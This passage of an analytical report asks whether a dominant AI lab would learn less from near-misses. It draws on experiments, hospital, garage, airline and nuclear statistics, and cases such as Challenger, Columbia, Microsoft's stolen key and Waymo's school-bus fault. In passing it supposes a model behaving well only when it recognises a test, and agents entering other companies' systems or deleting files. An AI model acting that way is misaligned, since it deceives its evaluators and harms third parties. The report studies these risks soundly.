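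Lucky participants also took more risk. In three of the experiments, they could accept a small certain payment or bet on getting at least a chosen number of the next five tosses right. In the versions that paid in dollars, getting all five right earned $8. People with more early successes chose harder targets. Those who knew more about probability rated their ability to predict the coin lower, but past luck affected them about as much as it affected others.

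The effect of success was small, however, and bad luck lowered confidence more than good luck raised it. Unusually lucky people often expected only slightly more than ten correct predictions, while unusually unlucky people tended to expect a number further below ten. One serious failure might therefore change a lab's expectations more than several clean releases would, but a lab on a success streak has not had such a failure.

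Roberts and colleagues also found a stronger effect in people who changed their predictions more often, and suggest that these people saw false connections between their choices and the results. A lab that revises its tests before every release could similarly credit the latest revision for a clean record. But the outcome of a release, unlike that of a coin toss, depends partly on skill, so some increase in confidence is justified.

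Pino Audia, Edwin Locke and Ken Smith studied longer-lasting success in *The Paradox of Success* (2000), using company records and a laboratory experiment that took each participant about three hours. In ten years of data on airlines and trucking companies, firms with more past success were more likely to keep their old strategies after a radical change in their industry, and their performance suffered. Successful participants in the experiment also tended to keep their old strategies after such a change. They were more satisfied and more confident in their strategies, set themselves higher goals, and sought less information from critics.

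The finding about critics may matter most for a dominant lab, because it concerns safety feedback that the lab could still get but chooses not to seek. The higher goals also complicate the theory that rising targets keep successful organisations searching for new methods, because people can aim higher and still assume that their present methods will be enough. But Audia and colleagues studied business strategy, not safety, and a firm can be successful without being dominant.

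### Real money and real hazards

Most of the near-miss experiments asked people to imagine a situation. But Heinrich, Seifert and Then (2019), in *Near-losses in insurance markets*, gave 160 participants real money to lose, and found no increase in risk-taking after near-losses. Participants watched a wheel with 18 fields, one of them black. If it stopped on black, anyone without insurance lost 18 units of the experiment's currency, so insurance was worth one unit on average. A near-loss meant the wheel stopped on a field next to the black one.

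In each of 18 rounds, buyers stated the most they would pay for insurance, and sellers, who began with a policy, stated the least they would accept for it. In two versions of the experiment, a random draw set the price, which gave people a reason to state their true values. In the third, groups of eight traded with one another. The table shows the estimated change in prices after a near-loss. A rise means more caution.

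| Version | Participants | Buyers | Sellers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random price, others' offers hidden | 32 | −0.15 | +0.08 |
| Random price, others' offers shown | 64 | +0.17 | +0.04 |
| Trading within the group | 64 | +0.23 | +0.14 |

Only the rise among buyers in the trading groups, about a tenth of the average offer, was statistically significant at the 5% level. Heinrich and colleagues think uncertainty about other people explains it. A buyer who is not worried by the near-loss may still expect others to be, and offer more to avoid losing the policy to them. But buyers' reactions did not differ significantly between the trading groups and the people who only saw one another's offers, so the presence of other opinions may explain part of the change.

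The results do not refute Dillon and Tinsley, because participants could see that the risk was exactly one in 18, so a near-loss gave them no new information. Staff at an AI lab never know the odds that precisely. They have to judge what a near-miss implies about the risk, which leaves more room for error.

It also seems to matter whether the wheel stops just before the losing field or just past it. Wu, van Dijk, Li and colleagues (2017) used a similar wheel in *On the Counterfactual Nature of Gambling Near‐misses*, with 51 people in one experiment and 104 in another. Near-losses made people feel luckier. According to Heinrich and colleagues' summary of the betting results, people became more cautious when the wheel stopped just before the losing field and less cautious when it had just passed it. Most near-losses in Heinrich and colleagues' own experiment were of the first kind. The wheel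 missed the losing field by one field in both cases, so the different reactions fit Tinsley and colleagues' finding that people respond to how they interpret the event.

Studies of real hazards also show mixed results. *Risk perceptions and mitigation behaviors of residents following a near-miss wildfire* surveyed residents before and after a fire that nearly reached them. Afterwards, the residents thought the risk was lower, but more of them intended to take precautions, though these were intentions and not completed work. Dillon cites research on Hurricane Bertha, which missed South Carolina in 1996 after people there had evacuated. That experience had only a minor influence on whether they evacuated for the next hurricane, Fran. However, those residents had taken precautions that proved unnecessary, which is closer to a false alarm than to getting away with a risk.

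### Applying the results to a dominant lab

The experiments make it likely that some staff at an AI lab would read some near-misses as successes, but they do not establish that the lab as a whole would. A company can employ people to look for near-misses and keep lasting records of them, but it can also lose warnings as reports pass from engineers to executives. Dillon says it is an open question which experience will prevail in a group decision when some members have had a resilient near-miss and others a vulnerable one. Research on whole companies avoids this problem but lacks the control of an experiment.

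The stakes were also low. Dillon and Tinsley offered students payoffs in their mission task, but nobody's career or company depended on the result. People might think harder about a real release, or they might defend a decision more stubbornly after spending a year on it. Dillon and Tinsley also worked on most of the studies on managers and hurricanes, so the evidence is less independent than the number of papers suggests.

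None of these experiments varied market position. Heinrich and colleagues put people in a market, but every buyer had the same budget and no participant dominated the others. Researchers could test the effect of market position directly by giving teams of engineers the same near-miss report and asking whether they would release the model or investigate first. Half the teams would read that their nearest rival was a month behind, and the other half that it was two years behind. Within each half, the researchers could also vary whether the company had 20% or 80% of the customers. If teams with a two-year lead investigated more often, that would support the view that a lead gives developers time for safety. If they recorded the near-miss as a success more often, a long lead would be making the error worse. They might also recognise fewer near-misses but investigate a larger share of those they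 recognised.

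## Statistical studies of competition, market power and safety

Researchers have compared organisations in real industries to find out whether they are safer when they face more competition, earn more money or have a better reputation. For example, some hospitals and garages have several competitors nearby and others have none. These comparisons come closer than experiments to showing the effects of market dominance, because no experimenter can give one team 80% of a market for ten years.

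Most of these studies measure how safe an organisation is, and few measure how well it learns. Suppose one lab's agents cause 20 serious errors in one year and 10 in the next, while another lab's agents cause six in each year. The second lab is safer, but only the first has improved. A study could therefore find that dominant firms are safer even if they are slower to find new faults.

### English hospitals after 2006

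In January 2006, England's National Health Service (NHS) began requiring family doctors to offer patients a choice of five hospitals. Until then, doctors had usually referred patients to the local hospital that held the contract. The government also phased in a fixed price for each treatment, so hospitals could no longer compete on price.

The reform put pressure on hospitals with others nearby but very little on isolated ones. In *Death by Market Power*, Gaynor, Moreno-Serra and Propper (2011) used data from 160 hospitals to compare how death rates changed in the two groups between 2003 and 2007. They measured competition with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of the hospitals' market shares. If three hospitals treat 50%, 30% and 20% of an area's patients, the index is 2,500 + 900 + 400 = 3,800. If the shares change to 40%, 34% and 26%, it falls by about a tenth.

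After the reform, a 10% lower index was associated with 2.46% fewer deaths among patients admitted with heart attacks. The average death rate was 13.2%, so the difference was about a third of a percentage point, or roughly one death a year at a hospital of average size. Deaths from all causes were only about 0.7% lower. Hospitals with more competition did not spend more. The American Economic Association's *When hospitals compete, do patients win?* (2016), citing the version of the study published in 2013, reports that heart attack survival was 2.3 percentage points higher at the hospitals with the most competition than at those with the least.

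Gaynor and colleagues repeated the comparison for 2001 and 2003, before the reform, and found no effect. This makes it less likely that the two groups of hospitals were already diverging. But they had only one year of data after the reform. When they added the smaller hospitals and weighted each hospital by its number of patients, the effect on heart attack deaths shrank by about 45%. They found no effect on waiting times or on infections with MRSA, a drug-resistant bacterium.

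Heart attack patients rarely choose their hospital, because an ambulance takes them there. If competition saved their lives, it must have done so through general improvements that hospitals made to attract other patients. Better management may be one of those improvements. The American Economic Association cites a 2015 survey that found better management practices at English hospitals with more competition.

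Results from the United States are mixed. In Gaynor and colleagues' summary of earlier work, Kessler and McClellan found that heart attack patients were more likely to die in areas where a few hospitals dominated, but Gowrisankaran and Town found the opposite around Los Angeles.

### Emissions tests in New York

New York State licenses private garages to test cars' emissions and fixes the price of the test. Drivers want their cars to pass, and the people who breathe the exhaust have no say in which garage a driver uses. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million tests at 11,423 garages between 2007 and 2010, and counted each garage's competitors within 0.2 miles.

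Each additional competitor was associated with a pass rate about 0.07 percentage points higher. Since 7% of cars failed on average, this was equivalent to garages passing about one in every 100 cars that should have failed for each additional competitor. Adjusting for the neighbourhood and for each car's model, age and mileage raised the estimate to 0.09 points. Garages had a financial reason to be lenient, because drivers whose cars failed were 11% less likely to return the following year, and a regular customer can spend thousands of dollars a year on repairs.

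Garages with others nearby might pass more cars because the cars in those places are better maintained, or because neighbouring garages teach one another how to cheat. Bennett and colleagues checked this with garages that test only their own organisation's vehicles, such as a police department's, and so have no customers to lose. These garages were no more lenient when they had others nearby. The effect was also absent for luxury cars, whose owners seldom switch garages.

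Comparing older and newer cars provided another check, because older cars were easier to pass dishonestly. A mechanic can hide a fault by wiping the codes stored in the car's computer, but this also resets several indicators, and the test rejects a car with too many of them unset. The rules allowed two unset indicators on cars from 2000 or earlier and only one on newer cars. Each extra competitor raised the pass rate by about 0.25 points for older cars and had almost no effect for newer ones.

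New garages responded to competition more strongly than established ones. Most new garages closed within two years and they could not attract customers by charging less, so they had a strong reason to offer an easy pass. If AI developers behave similarly, a new lab trying to win customers from the leader may cut more corners than the leader does.

Bennett and colleagues inferred cheating from pass rates rather than observing it directly. The garages also did not lack feedback, since a mechanic who wipes a fault code knows that the car has a fault. The study therefore supports the view that competition can weaken a firm's will to act on what it knows, but it has no bearing on whether dominance makes a firm less likely to notice faults.

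### Profits, targets and ownership

If a lead helps a developer by giving it spare money and time, more profitable companies should have fewer accidents. Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, tested this on 35 US airlines between 1957 and 1986, comparing each year's accidents with the previous year's operating profit margin. A margin 7.6 percentage points higher, a typical difference in the data, was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the accident rates of the early 1980s, that would be a fall from 3.42 to 3.17 accidents per million departures.

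That estimate was just within the range that chance could explain, but the estimated effect was larger and more precise when Rose compared each airline only with its own record in other years. This comparison also makes it less likely that the result arose because some airlines had good managers who produced both profits and safety.

The relationship was strongest among smaller airlines, and Rose found no clear effect on accidents at the largest. She suggests that the largest may have had less trouble paying for safety, or that the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator, may have supervised them more closely. Either way, extra profit would do little to improve safety at a company that was already large and well funded. Accident risk also did not rise after 1978, when the government deregulated the industry and airlines began to compete more freely.

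Rose also studied incidents, meaning hazards that did not end in an accident, and her results show that counts of them can mislead. International flights had a 35% higher accident risk than domestic flights but at most 5% as many reported incidents. She thinks under-reporting is at least part of the reason, since the FAA probably knew less about events abroad. Among the largest airlines, higher profits were associated with more reported incidents. These airlines may have had more hazards in profitable years, or they may have reported a larger share of them.

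Profit targets may matter as well as profits. Peter Madsen, who also worked on the study of NASA's near-miss reports, examined 133 US airlines between 1990 and 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines' profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when they were doing much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% deviation from an airline's profit goal, in either direction, went with a 7% lower likelihood of an accident. One explanation is that managers who are close to a target can reach it with a small saving on maintenance. A dominant AI lab would also have targets, and its managers might be most tempted to skip a test when the lab was slightly short of one.

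US nuclear power is a closer test of Hicks's idea that monopolists prefer a quiet life. Traditional utilities sold electricity at regulated prices based on their costs, which weakened their incentive to keep a reactor running. From the late 1990s, about half of the country's reactors passed to independent companies that sold power at market prices. Some policymakers feared that the new owners would neglect safety to save money. *Corporate Incentives and Nuclear Safety* (Hausman, 2014) compared these reactors with those that stayed under price regulation and found that safety improved after the change.

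Hausman found that after nuclear reactors changed owners, there were fewer fires, fewer unplanned power changes that indicate a malfunction and fewer serious enforcement actions, and workers were exposed to less radiation. She argues that the new owners maintained and managed their plants better because they lost a lot of money whenever a reactor was shut down. The estimates are imprecise because such events are rare, and she could not measure the risk of a catastrophe.

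Lei and Tsai (2019), in *Market deregulation and nuclear safety*, reanalysed the evidence on emergency shutdowns, correcting what they considered errors in data and method. The estimated effect of deregulation became much smaller, and it was no longer statistically significant without 2008 and 2009. Hausman (2019) responded to their criticisms in *Comment*. The evidence that competition made reactors safer is therefore weak, but neither analysis found the increase in danger that critics had feared.

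### Reputation and car recalls

*The liability of good reputation* (Rhee and Haunschild, 2006) found that US car buyers punished respected carmakers more than others for recalls, possibly because they expected better. A good reputation can give a company some of the protection that dominance does, if customers assume that its products are safe, but in this study it was a liability. Buyers can punish a carmaker only if they have other cars to choose from, so a respected AI lab with a decisive lead would have less to fear from disappointed customers.

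*Does Reputation Contribute to Reducing Organizational Errors?* (Rhee, 2009) examined how well carmakers reduced their defects, which is closer to measuring learning. Rhee expected the most improvement from carmakers with poor reputations, because they fell short of their targets, and from those with good reputations, because they had high standards and spare resources. The study found that carmakers with middling reputations did worst. They may have done well enough to avoid alarm without having much of a reputation to protect.

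That result counts against a simple claim that high standing stops an organisation from learning. But reputation is not market share, and a highly regarded carmaker still has competitors. Recalls are also an imperfect measure of defects, because a company that looks harder for faults may recall more cars than one that ignores them, even if its cars are safer. A carmaker's reputation may also matter differently from that of its models, as Majid and Rhee (2018), in *Firm/product reputation and new-product recalls*, found that the two can have contrasting effects.

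Good standing may also make managers less responsive to criticism. Astvansh, Wang and Wei (2022), in *The effects of the news media on a firm's voluntary product recalls*, found that the volume of news coverage affected how many voluntary recalls companies made for serious defects, but less so when the media rated a company's products highly. Managers with good reviews may see a critical article as an exception. At a dominant AI lab, a year of enthusiastic reviews could make it easier for managers to dismiss a journalist's report that an agent had sent private files to the wrong person.

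### When competition makes products safer

Competition seems to have helped in hospitals and done harm in garages. Three conditions help explain the difference: whether buyers can judge safety, whether they suffer the harm themselves, and whether a regulator can detect and punish unsafe conduct.

| Setting | Could buyers judge safety? | Who bore the harm? | What did the regulator do? | Result of more competition |
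|---|---|---|---|---|
| English hospitals | Partly | Patients | Fixed prices and published data on quality | Fewer deaths |
| New York garages | They cared more about passing | Mostly other people | Audited garages, but not every test | More lenient tests |
| US nuclear reactors | Hardly | Workers and neighbours | Could shut down unsafe plants | Safety no worse, possibly better |

There are too few cases to say how much each condition matters, and the settings differ in other ways. However, the government fixed prices for both the hospitals and the garages, so they had to compete on quality as their customers saw it, which meant good treatment for patients and a certificate for drivers.

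Competition can also fail when buyers want safety but cannot assess it. Airline passengers, for example, can easily compare fares and legroom but have no simple way to compare maintenance. In a chapter on the economics of airline safety, Savage notes that safety may be an airline's most important quality, but airlines rarely compete on it openly. He attributes this to market failures that leave the main airlines with little reason to differ.

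English hospitals had competed under less favourable conditions in the 1990s, when local health authorities negotiated prices with them and had very little information about quality. Gaynor and colleagues cite research by Propper and others, which found that competition reduced quality when prices were negotiable. Buyers who can see prices but not death rates tend to favour cheaper hospitals.

Regulators matter most when the harm falls on outsiders. Hausman emphasises that her explanation depends on a regulator strong enough to close unsafe plants. Without that threat, a reactor's owner might keep it running with a fault that put only the neighbours at risk. Regulatory scrutiny before a plant opens may also help. *Uranium Triangle* (2022), a study of US reactor licensing, found that the longer regulators reviewed a reactor before licensing it to operate, the fewer reportable safety events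 it later had. The result held up under many statistical controls, but regulators did not choose at random which reactors to review longer, so the reviews may not have caused the difference.

A regulator is not enough if it cannot observe the conduct that matters. According to Bennett and colleagues, New York audited every garage at least once in 2010 and suspended or revoked 175 licences. But the average garage carried out about 600 tests a year, so an inspector who watched one would learn little about the rest, particularly if the mechanic suspected an audit.

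### Applying the three conditions to AI models

Customers can judge some kinds of AI safety well, since a company will notice if a coding agent deletes its files. For these kinds, the hospital study is the best guide, and it supports the earlier point that a lab has less reason to fix faults when customers cannot leave. Customers may also stay with a supplier because switching is expensive, which is also a concern in the case of Microsoft's security failures.

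Rare faults are much harder for a customer to detect. The coding agent with a one in a thousand chance of a destructive error has a 61% chance of finishing 500 jobs cleanly. An agent with half that error rate has a 78% chance, so a bank that tried both would quite often see two perfect records and choose the cheaper agent. An independent body could combine results from hundreds of customers and publish an error rate for each lab. This would make the market more like the English hospital system after 2006, although AI labs could still compete on price.

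Other faults may please the customer at someone else's expense, as when an agent enters another company's systems to finish a client's job. A criminal may prefer a model that will help write malware. If a lab makes its model refuse such requests, some customers will move to a less strict competitor, as drivers did in New York. Legitimate users may also leave if the model wrongly refuses their work. For these faults, dominance could improve safety, because a lab whose customers are unlikely to leave risks less by being strict. This agrees with the racing model, in which a longer lead allows more caution.

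Customers never find out about some faults, so those faults don't affect which model they choose. For example, a model might behave well whenever it recognises a test and less well at other times. More competition would give a lab little reason to look for this fault, and might leave it less time to do so. Finding it would depend on the lab's own staff, outside researchers and regulators.

The effect of dominance should therefore depend on the kind of fault. A lab that gained a decisive lead might become slower to fix errors that annoy its customers and stricter about requests that endanger other people. A safety score that combined both kinds of fault could stay the same because the two changes offset each other.

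A regulator with the power to suspend unsafe models could replace some of the pressure that competitors provide. A lab earning $100 million a day from a model would lose $1 billion if the regulator suspended that model for ten days, whether or not the lab had competitors. A dominant lab would have more revenue at risk than a small one, and so a stronger incentive to prevent serious faults. But a government might hesitate to suspend a model that hospitals and banks relied on if no other lab offered a good substitute.

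The threat of suspension could also discourage staff from recording near-misses, since each record might become evidence against the lab. Unplanned power changes at nuclear plants usually injure nobody, but data on them is still collected. An AI regulator would need equivalent data to learn of cases such as the agent with the expired password.

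## Investigations of organisations with long success records or large leads

Accident investigators can read memos and question the people who wrote them to find out what managers thought when a warning arrived. They have done this at NASA, Microsoft and Waymo, an AI developer with a large lead over its US rivals in driverless taxis. Statistics can link an airline's accidents to its profits, but they cannot show what its managers thought.

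### NASA before Challenger

By January 1986 NASA had flown the space shuttle 24 times without losing a crew. The shuttle was the country's only crewed spacecraft, and the government had made it the main launcher for its own satellites. On the 25th flight, Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch and all seven people on board died.

Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel boosters. Two rubber O-rings sealed each joint. Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, had based the joint on one in the Air Force's Titan III rocket, which had a good record. It had added the second ring as a backup. Engineers expected the rings to stay undamaged, but after the second shuttle flight, in 1981, they found that gas had eaten into one of them.

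More boosters came back with eroded rings. An experiment suggested that a ring would still seal with about three times as much rubber missing, so officials claimed a safety factor of three. Feynman objected that the designers had never meant the rings to erode, so erosion was a sign that something was wrong and could not be evidence of safety. On a flight in April 1985, gas burned through one of the main rings and damaged its backup. NASA formally restricted further launches, then waived the restriction for each flight that followed.

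The sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalisation of deviance in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). She found that managers had mostly followed the safety rules, although she had expected to find them breaking rules to stay on schedule. After each sign of damage, engineers acknowledged the problem, studied it and concluded that the risk was acceptable. Each safe flight then made it easier to reach the same conclusion again. This differs from fine-tuning, in which people knowingly trim a margin, because the engineers believed they were keeping to their standard even as the amount of damage they considered normal kept growing.

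The night before the launch, with unusually cold weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers advised against flying below 53°F (12°C), the lowest joint temperature on any earlier flight. Lawrence Mulloy, who managed the boosters for NASA, replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch, next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers.

NASA and Thiokol had compared temperatures only for flights with damaged O-rings. Some of those launches had been warm and some cold, so temperature did not seem to matter much. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the Challenger accident for the president, added the undamaged flights, using data that NASA and Thiokol already had. O-rings were damaged on three of the 20 flights at 66°F or above, and on all four at 63°F or below. If temperature had made no difference, the chance that all four of the coldest flights would be among the seven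 damaged ones was about 1 in 300.

NASA's record of 24 safe shuttle flights was very weak evidence about the risk of losing a shuttle. If the working engineers were right that about one flight in 100 would end in a loss, NASA still had a 79% chance of completing 24 flights safely. The record was therefore almost as compatible with the engineers' estimate as with the managers' figure of 1 in 100,000.

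### Columbia and the lessons of Challenger

NASA stopped flying for 32 months, redesigned the joint and set up a new safety office. It then completed 87 missions without losing a crew. On 1 February 2003, Columbia broke up on its way back to Earth, and seven more astronauts died. During the launch, a piece of insulating foam had come off the fuel tank and made a hole in the left wing.

NASA's design requirements did not allow foam to hit the shuttle. But the Columbia Accident Investigation Board found that foam had come off on 65 of the 79 missions for which it had pictures. The foam usually damaged some heat tiles, which technicians repaired between flights, so staff came to think of it as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's, a large piece of foam hit one of the boosters. It came from the same part of the tank as the piece that later hit Columbia. Managers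 ordered a study and kept flying while they waited for it.

Engineers who saw film of foam striking Columbia asked for pictures of the wing in orbit. Managers refused because they had already decided that the foam did not endanger the flight. To get the pictures, the engineers would have had to show that the shuttle was unsafe, although the usual rule is that it must be shown to be safe. Thiokol's engineers had faced the same reversal the night before Challenger's launch.

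The board concluded that NASA had never fixed the organisational causes of the Challenger accident. Vaughan worked with the board on its comparison of the two accidents, so the board's agreement with her theory is not independent support for it. NASA did react differently to its next near-miss, in July 2005, when a large piece of foam came off the tank and missed the shuttle on the first flight after Columbia. It did not fly another shuttle for almost a year.

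### Pressure without a close rival

In their survey of catastrophic risks from AI, Dan Hendrycks and his co-authors argue that disasters can happen without competitive pressure. Their example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger in 1986, when the space race with the Soviet Union had largely died down. If they are right, a decisive lead would not by itself protect an AI lab from accidents.

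The space race was over by the time of the Challenger accident, but NASA was still under heavy pressure. It had justified the shuttle's cost by promising frequent flights. It flew nine missions in 1985 and was aiming for 24 a year by 1990. The Rogers Commission found that the schedule had overstretched the programme, and that technicians were taking parts from one shuttle to get another ready. NASA was also competing with Europe's Ariane rocket for commercial satellites. Challenger is therefore a poor example of an accident without competition, but it shows that schedule pressure can outlast the rivalry that started a programme.

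Columbia is a better example for Hendrycks and his co-authors. By 2003, Russia was NASA's partner in building the International Space Station. Managers had set a deadline of 19 February 2004 for delivering a section of the station, and some had a screen saver that counted down to it. The shuttle programme's budget had lost about 40% of its purchasing power in a decade. Rivalry with the Soviet Union had given politicians a reason to pay for space flight, and once it ended, NASA had less money to spend on safety. This is a problem for the theory that a lead creates slack, because a dominant AI lab would have more time and money for safety only if its owners let it keep them.

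### Microsoft and the stolen key

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China broke into email accounts, including the US commerce secretary's, at 22 organisations. They took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. In its *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the Cyber Safety Review Board, a panel of officials and private experts that the government had set up to investigate such attacks, blamed a series of avoidable errors at Microsoft.

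When someone logs in to an email service, the provider issues a digital pass and signs it with a secret key. Anyone who has the key can forge passes. The hackers had a key that Microsoft created in 2016 for personal accounts, and a separate flaw let passes signed with it open business accounts too. Microsoft had meant to retire the key in March 2021. But it stopped replacing keys by hand that year after a large outage, and it had not finished a system to replace them automatically. It also had no alert to warn staff that a key was too old.

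Customers complain immediately about an outage, but an old key can remain in place for years without anyone outside the company noticing. Microsoft's staff may have judged the decision by whether outages followed. If so, each month without one would have seemed to confirm it.

Security researchers link the same hackers to attacks on more than two dozen companies in 2009 and to the theft of login codes from the security firm RSA in 2011. The Cyber Safety Review Board found that the other major cloud providers had since redesigned their systems to deal with this kind of attack. Google, one of the companies attacked in 2009, began recording most passes in a database so it could recognise forgeries, and replaced its keys automatically where it could. Amazon used narrowly limited keys that were much less useful to a thief.

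This comparison is the strongest evidence that Microsoft failed to learn from others, but it does not show that dominance was the reason. Amazon had a larger share of the cloud infrastructure market than Microsoft, and Google dominated internet search. Microsoft was strongest in office software and workplace email. A government department that uses Microsoft for its documents, email and logins cannot easily move to another supplier, so any threat to leave is weak. The board wrote that Microsoft's central position required the highest standards of security, but it did not investigate whether that position had made the company careless.

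Microsoft learned of the break-in from a customer, the State Department. On 15 June 2023, the department's security staff noticed unusual access to their mail. The next day, "Big Yellow Taxi", an alert they had written themselves, went off several times. It had given false alarms before, but they investigated and called Microsoft.

The alert worked only because the State Department paid for a premium licence that included detailed access logs. The Commerce Department and the British victims did not have that licence. When Commerce asked for records of what the hackers had done, Microsoft could not supply a full history, because it had not kept those logs for customers without the licence. Microsoft had more than a billion customers who might have warned it of an attack, but charging extra for the logs reduced the number who could. The Cyber Safety Review Board noted that some other cloud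 providers also charged for such logs and said all of them should stop.

Once Microsoft understood the problem, it quickly blocked the stolen key, fixed the flaw within days and drew up 46 hypotheses about how the theft could have happened. In September 2023 it announced that the key had probably leaked through a file saved when a system crashed. It soon found that it had no evidence that the key had been in any such file. It admitted this to the board in November, but did not correct its public statement until March 2024, after repeated questions. Microsoft had described the errors as "not material". The board disagreed, because customers who thought Microsoft had found the cause could not judge their own risk.

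The Cyber Safety Review Board called Microsoft's security culture "inadequate" and said the company had drifted from Bill Gates's 2002 instruction to all staff to choose security over new features. In May 2024 the chief executive, Satya Nadella, gave staff much the same instruction and tied part of senior executives' pay to security. The following month Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, told Congress that the company accepted responsibility for every failing the board had identified. These were serious commitments, but Gates's commitment was also serious, and it weakened over time.

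The board could not check whether the new ones lasted, because in January 2025 the Department of Homeland Security dismissed the members of all its advisory committees, including the board's, who were then investigating Chinese attacks on US telephone companies.

### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, is the closest of the three cases to a dominant AI developer. Axios' *Robotaxi rankings show Waymo lead, China's rise* (2026) reports that Waymo provided more than 500,000 paid trips a week in 11 US cities with 3,500 cars. Tesla had 69 driverless taxis registered in Texas, where it ran its fully driverless service. In California, Waymo provided all paid robotaxi rides, according to The Road to Autonomy's *100% of California's Paid Robotaxi Rides Belong to Waymo*.

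Waymo's share of users was less secure. Apptopia, which tracks app use, found that this share, measured across the three main US driverless taxi apps, fell from about 79% in January 2026 to 69% in June, mostly because of growth at Zoox, which Amazon owns. Passengers could also take a taxi with a human driver.

US drivers must stop for a school bus with its red lights flashing and stop sign extended. In the autumn of 2025, some Waymo cars stopped and then drove on while children could still be crossing. Waymo explained the fault in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the US road-safety regulator, NHTSA. Its cars were programmed not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. After a software update changed how they predicted what other road users would do, some cars wrongly calculated that they were in the bus's way and should move.

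| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-September 2025 | Waymo installs the faulty update in most of its cars |
| 22 September | Waymo's monitoring records the first case it later links to the fault |
| 17 October | NHTSA opens an investigation after an incident in Atlanta |
| 5 to 17 November | Waymo installs a correction |
| 20 November | The Austin school district has counted 19 violations |
| 10 December | Waymo files a recall for the correction it has already made |
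| Mid-January 2026 | Austin's count reaches 24 |
| 6 November 2026 | NHTSA opens an inquiry into whether the correction worked |

Waymo's internal feedback worked to some extent. Its monitoring picked up the September case even though the police had issued no ticket, and its engineers found the fault in October while investigating a rise in such events. Waymo's size probably helped, because its cars were driving about two million miles a week. NHTSA used the same mileage to argue that the Atlanta incident was unlikely to be the first of its kind.

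But much of the evidence came from cameras that Waymo did not own. The Atlanta incident prompted the Austin school district to review footage from its own buses, and it found violations dating back to the first week of classes in August (FOX 7 Austin, *Waymo to file voluntary software recall regarding self-driving cars*). Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had recorded nine violations since May. The faulty update did not exist in May, and Waymo had not yet installed it widely in August, so some of these violations probably had other causes. Koopman argues in *The Waymo School Bus Problem* that many more violations probably occurred where school buses have no cameras.

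Waymo and the Austin school district (Austin ISD) described the same events in the two ways that Dillon and Tinsley's experiments would suggest. Waymo told the regulator that no collision had occurred and that the sensors its cars use to avoid people had been working throughout. Austin ISD wrote of a car that passed a bus moments after a student had crossed in front of it, while the student was still in the road. Before deciding on a recall, Waymo's safety board also looked at how often human drivers pass school buses illegally. That comparison helps judge whether driverless cars make the roads safer overall, but it does not help explain why a particular car drove on.

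### Whether the correction worked

Austin ISD complained in November that five of the 19 violations it had recorded happened after Waymo wrote to say that updates were in place. Waymo sent that letter on 5 November, the day it started installing the correction, and did not finish until the 17th, so some of the cars involved may still have had the old software. The later violations are harder to explain this way. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (Ekbatani, 2026) includes a photograph of cars that Waymo brought to Austin in December to test its software on the district's buses. The district still recorded another violation on 12 January.

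That violation had a different cause. The National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, describes it in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). The Waymo car stopped for the bus and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past. Five cars with human drivers also passed the bus illegally during the same stop.

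Waymo's engineers had corrected the fault they found in October, but a parent or a bus driver would see the January case as the same problem happening again. An AI lab could make a similar mistake after its model deletes a customer's files. Its engineers might trace the deletion to a badly worded instruction, rewrite the instruction and close the case, even though the model can still delete files for other reasons. Counting every deletion, whatever its cause, would show whether the customer's problem had gone away.

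The Austin district asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children travel to and from school. Topka, who runs the regulator's defects office, asked Waymo whether it would agree. Waymo refused, saying its recent corrections were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025).

Waymo was more cautious about two other faults in 2026. NHTSA recorded that the company tightened its limits on driving in bad weather when its cars risked driving into floodwater. Waymo also restricted motorway driving when NHTSA dealt with a fault that could take cars into closed construction zones. These faults endangered Waymo's own passengers, while the school bus fault endangered children outside the car. The difference fits the pattern in the New York emissions tests, where garages were lenient about harm to other people. But Waymo also believed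 it had a permanent fix for the school bus fault, and had none ready for the other two. It would probably also have lost more trips by stopping service in the morning and afternoon to avoid school buses.

The question was still open in November 2026. The regulator's new inquiry covers 2,895 cars, and Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that most of the violations under review happened after Waymo said every car had the fix. International Business Times' *Waymo's Driverless Cars Have a School Bus Problem* (2026) identifies the cars as those with Waymo's fifth-generation driving system.

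*La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo pour des infractions* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports Waymo's reply that it had received no tickets involving school buses since March. In the autumn of 2025, it had received 12 for the original fault in about seven weeks. At that rate, it would have received more than 30 in the 20 or so weeks of school between March and November. The difference is too large to be luck, so Waymo's cars have probably improved a lot, unless police and schools stopped issuing tickets. If so, the company did learn, but only several months after declaring the problem solved.

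### Cruise, a company trying to catch up

General Motors' Cruise was Waymo's main US rival in 2023 and was expanding quickly. On 2 October that year, a car driven by a human hit a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise car. The Cruise car hit her and stopped, then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over.

Cruise's written report to NHTSA left out the dragging. In meetings with officials the next day, its staff played a video of the crash without mentioning the dragging, and a poor internet connection interrupted some of the showings. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and its chief executive resigned in November. The company admitted in 2024 to filing a false report, and General Motors stopped funding its driverless taxis that December.

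Waymo behaved differently after one of its cars hit a child near a school in Santa Monica on 23 January 2026. According to NHTSA, the company reported the collision the same day, five days before it filed the crash report that a federal order requires.

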